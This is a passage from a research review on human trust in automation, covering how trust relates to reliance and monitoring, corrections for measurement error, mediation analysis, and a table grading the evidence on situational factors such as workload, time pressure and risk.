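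It is more useful to define trust and self-confidence separately. The automation's reliability can change trust without changing self-confidence, and task difficulty can do the reverse, so a single measure would hide which had changed. The remedies would also differ, since people who doubt themselves need practice and people who doubt the machine need evidence about it. A combined definition also undermines the subtraction rule, because if a person's trust rating already means "better than me", subtracting their self-confidence counts it twice.

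Other models also treat parts of the situation as separate from trust. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, whether a person takes a risk depends on both their trust and the risk they perceive, so the same trust can lead to different behaviour. *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* includes the trade-off people make between speed and accuracy. Its developers calibrated the model with data from 33 people supervising a simulated swarm with an automated aid. In the model, the aid's speed and reliability affect trust, while the importance people give to each affects whether they rely on the aid.

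### How closely trust and reliance go together

In experiments that measured both, trust and reliance were only weakly correlated on average, so a condition that changes one may not change the other. Patton's review of these experiments lists 25 correlations from ten papers, ranging from −.23 to .71. Patton gives their weighted mean as .15 in the results and .13 in the discussion. At .15, differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance.

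Both figures are approximate. The listed correlations average .165 when weighted by number of participants and .145 when unweighted. About half of the weight comes from five correlations in a 2020 paper by Chien and colleagues, which apparently counts some participants more than once. Without that paper, the weighted average is .10. The average may also be too high because a paper by Wiczorek and Meyer gave no figure for a correlation that was not significant. The average is small in all of these calculations.

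Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, the journal version of the review, likewise describe the average correlation between trust and reliance across people as quite low. They also found that when automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

The extremes of the range are less informative than they look. The correlation of .71 comes from six people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97. But some of the variation between studies is real. Trust and compliance correlated at .44 among 120 people in one of Chien's conditions, and at −.22 among 98 people in a study by Huegli and colleagues. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large in samples of that size. The link between trust and reliance therefore seems to be stronger in some settings than in others, which is consistent with the situation moderating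 it.

Trust had a somewhat closer link with monitoring. Patton reports an average correlation of −.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, so people with more trust tended to look less. This average leaves out an experiment in which people clicked to see more information, which takes more effort than a glance. With that experiment included, the average is −.14.

Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the −.31 correlation between monitoring and trust is a simple average of three correlations from only 41 people. Two of the three, −.25 and −.27, come from the same 35 people, and neither is significant by itself. People can also monitor less without trusting less, as they did under higher load in a 2017 experiment by Zhang and Yang.

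Patton found only four suitable papers on workload and set one aside because its manipulation had not made people busier. Zhang and Yang found no effect of load on trust or reliance. Karpinsky and colleagues found that both trust and monitoring fell under higher load. In a 2019 experiment by Chien and colleagues, trust and compliance with alerts were higher under high load, but people relied on the absence of alerts most under low load. Patton calls these results inconclusive.

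No meta-analysis since then has settled the question. An earlier one, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), included 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies, but too few results on environmental factors to estimate their effect on trust.

### Reasons to doubt the low correlation

The true link between trust and reliance may be stronger than .15, because measurement error hides part of any correlation. The usual correction is:

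corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means how consistent a measure is, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. With illustrative values of .87 for a trust questionnaire and .60 for a measure of behaviour taken over a few trials, the corrected correlation is .15 / √(.87 × .60), or about .21. Trust would then account for about 4% of the variation in reliance instead of 2%. The corrected correlation would reach .50 if both measures had a reliability of .30, but measures that inconsistent would be almost useless.

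A more serious objection is that the design of many experiments can weaken the correlation between trust and reliance. Participants usually all use the same aid, so their trust varies less than it would among workers whose systems differ in quality. If the correlation were .40 across a full range of trust, halving the spread of the ratings would reduce it to about .21. Participants may also have little real choice about whether to rely on the aid, or no way to judge how much it is helping them, and Hoff and Bashir expected both conditions to weaken the link. The average correlation could therefore be low even if trust and reliance are strongly linked in settings where people can choose freely and see the results.

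The main objection is that Patton's correlations compare different people, whereas a situational factor changes the same person from one moment to the next. The invented figures below show how much a correlation across people can differ from the changes within one person.

| Operator | Trust at low load (1–10) | Trust at high load (1–10) | Use at low load | Use at high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
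| Ana | 3 | 4 | 70% | 80% |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 50% | 60% |
| Cara | 7 | 8 | 30% | 40% |

At each level of workload, the operators who trust the automation more use it less, so the correlation across people is −1. But each operator's use rises by ten points when their trust rises by one. This could happen if Ana doubts the automation but uses it because she lacks confidence in her own skill, while Cara trusts it but prefers to work by hand.

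The pasteurization plant may be a real example. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use among Lee and Moray's 18 participants, all between −.17 and −.23. But with so few people, these negative correlations could easily be due to chance, and Lee's trial-by-trial model predicted the operators' use of the controllers well, though trust was only one of its inputs.

Combining groups can create the opposite problem. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment on fact-checking with AI in which, across all participants, those who trusted the AI more agreed with it more (r = .425). But within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlation was negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35; the −.17 was not significant). The overall correlation must therefore reflect differences between the groups, not a tendency for the more trusting members of each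 group to agree with the AI more.

Trust ratings taken just before each decision would fit the question better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design in which people rate their trust after each problem, and the experimenters test whether the rating predicts switching to the AI's answer on the next one. Earlier studies cited in the paper measured people's general propensity to trust and found that it did not predict reliance. Because that propensity is a lasting trait, it could not explain why the same person accepts advice at one time and rejects it a few hours later.

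People's intentions may follow their trust more closely than their actions do. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires, reports that a three-item trust scale published by McGrath and colleagues in 2025 predicted people's intention to rely on an AI. Circumstances can still affect whether people act on their intentions. For example, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* argues that raising students' trust in human experts would not make them consult experts more while they feared being judged.

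These objections weaken the case for treating trust as unimportant, but they do not justify inferring trust from use. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) argues that researchers can attribute a trusting action to trust only after analysing the whole situation.

### What the mediation studies tested

Several experiments have tested directly whether a condition changes reliance by first changing trust. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Handley and colleagues, 2017), 88 people did a simulated flight task while a warning system monitored something else. The system was 90% reliable in one session and 60% in another. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. Half of the participants faced higher risk than the rest.

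The rate of false alarms affected how people responded to alerts, and the rate of misses affected how they responded to silence. The effect of false alarms worked through trust, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that the effect of misses did not. Chancey's dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), suggests that trust can play this role only when people face a noticeable choice and recognize a risk in it. An alert presents such a choice because the person has to act on it or ignore it, whereas silence does not require a decision.

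The results for risk come closest to showing a situational effect. Particular components of trust mediated the effect of false alarms only in the high-risk group. If this holds up, the situation determines whether trust affects behaviour, which is a form of moderation. But each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people and, as in Daly's experiment, a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

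An earlier experiment with 44 people, reported in Chancey's thesis *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2013), found a more limited role for trust. Trust mediated part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the warning system, but none of the effect of reliability on how fast they responded. Chancey cautioned against assuming that trust is the main link between a system and people's responses, and suggested that other variables might predict those responses better. Patton also cites a 2020 experiment by Hussein and colleagues, in which people supervised a swarm of drones, as evidence that trust mediates the effect of reliability.

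All of these experiments manipulated the system's errors, so they show how trust responds to evidence about the system. They do not show that trust carries the effect of workload or haste. The size of a mediated effect is a product:

mediated effect = a × b

The mediated effect is the product of a, the effect of the cause on trust, and b, the effect of trust on reliance. If reliability has an effect of 0.5 on trust, and trust has an effect of 0.4 on reliance, the mediated effect of reliability is 0.20. If a rise in workload has an effect of only 0.05 on trust, its mediated effect is 0.02, even though the effect of trust on reliance is still 0.4. If that rise in workload increased reliance by 0.25 in total, the other 0.23 would not have come through trust.

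Measuring b in an experiment on reliability therefore doesn't tell us a for workload. An experimenter could compare reliability and workload by varying them independently in one experiment and collecting trust ratings before each block. If trust mediated the effect of reliability but not that of workload, an insensitive questionnaire could not explain the difference, since it would have detected the change in trust that reliability caused.

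### The evidence for each condition

The table below grades the evidence on each condition. "Moderate" evidence comes from several experiments that agree, or from one large experiment, but has some flaw. "Weak" evidence consists of small samples, correlations or conflicting results. The middle column covers changes in reliance that do not depend on a change in trust, including those that result from changes in self-confidence. Risk has its own row because it affected the results of several experiments on other conditions.

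| Condition | Effect on trust | Effect on reliance by a route other than trust | Moderation of the link between trust and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Weak. More confident people's trust followed an aid's reliability more closely, but nobody had assigned them their confidence. | Moderate. It predicted use of the pasteurization controllers, Patton's aids and GPT-4, but not of Wiczorek and Meyer's aid. | Weak. Williams and colleagues and Patton found opposite patterns. |
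| Difficulty of the automated task | Weak for a direct effect, since trust stayed level in Patton's third experiment. Moderate for an effect through learning, since errors on easy tasks and corrected mistakes both change trust. | Moderate. People gave more weight to advice on hard photographs and used Patton's aid more with 15 ships than with 2. | Untested. |
| Workload from a concurrent task | Moderate for somewhat lower ratings, in three of four experiments by one research group. The reason is unclear. | Weak to moderate. Daly's warned participants and the aviators of Ranes and colleagues complied more when busy, but both samples were small. | Weak. Trust seemed to matter less under high load in Daly's experiment (p ≈ .055). |
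| Time pressure | Almost untested. | Moderate that reliance rises, in face matching, pathology and programming. None of these experiments compared trust under different deadlines. | Untested. |
| Mood | Weak. A difference appeared in one of three sessions in Stokes and colleagues' experiment, and Xu and Shirase found no overall effect. | No good evidence. Shirase found no link with reliance. | Untested. |
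| Expertise | Weak and inconsistent. Radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, while experts in data science trusted AI more. | Weak to moderate. Experts resisted wrong advice better in some studies, but most compared existing groups. | Weak. Trust predicted intended reliance slightly better among people with more financial knowledge in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, while trainee radiologists sometimes followed an AI because they trusted it. |
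| Organizational setting | Weak. Test pilots said that rumours and the system's builders had affected their trust, but these also gave them information about the system. | Moderate. Students accountable for accuracy made fewer errors with an aid, though they may also have trusted it less. | Largely untested. Compulsory use should weaken the link. |
| Risk | Weak. Higher load may affect trust differently when people have something to lose. | Weak. People relied more under higher risk in Lyons and Stokes's experiment, which did not measure trust. | Weak. Components of trust carried the effect of false alarms only in the high-risk group of Chancey and colleagues. |
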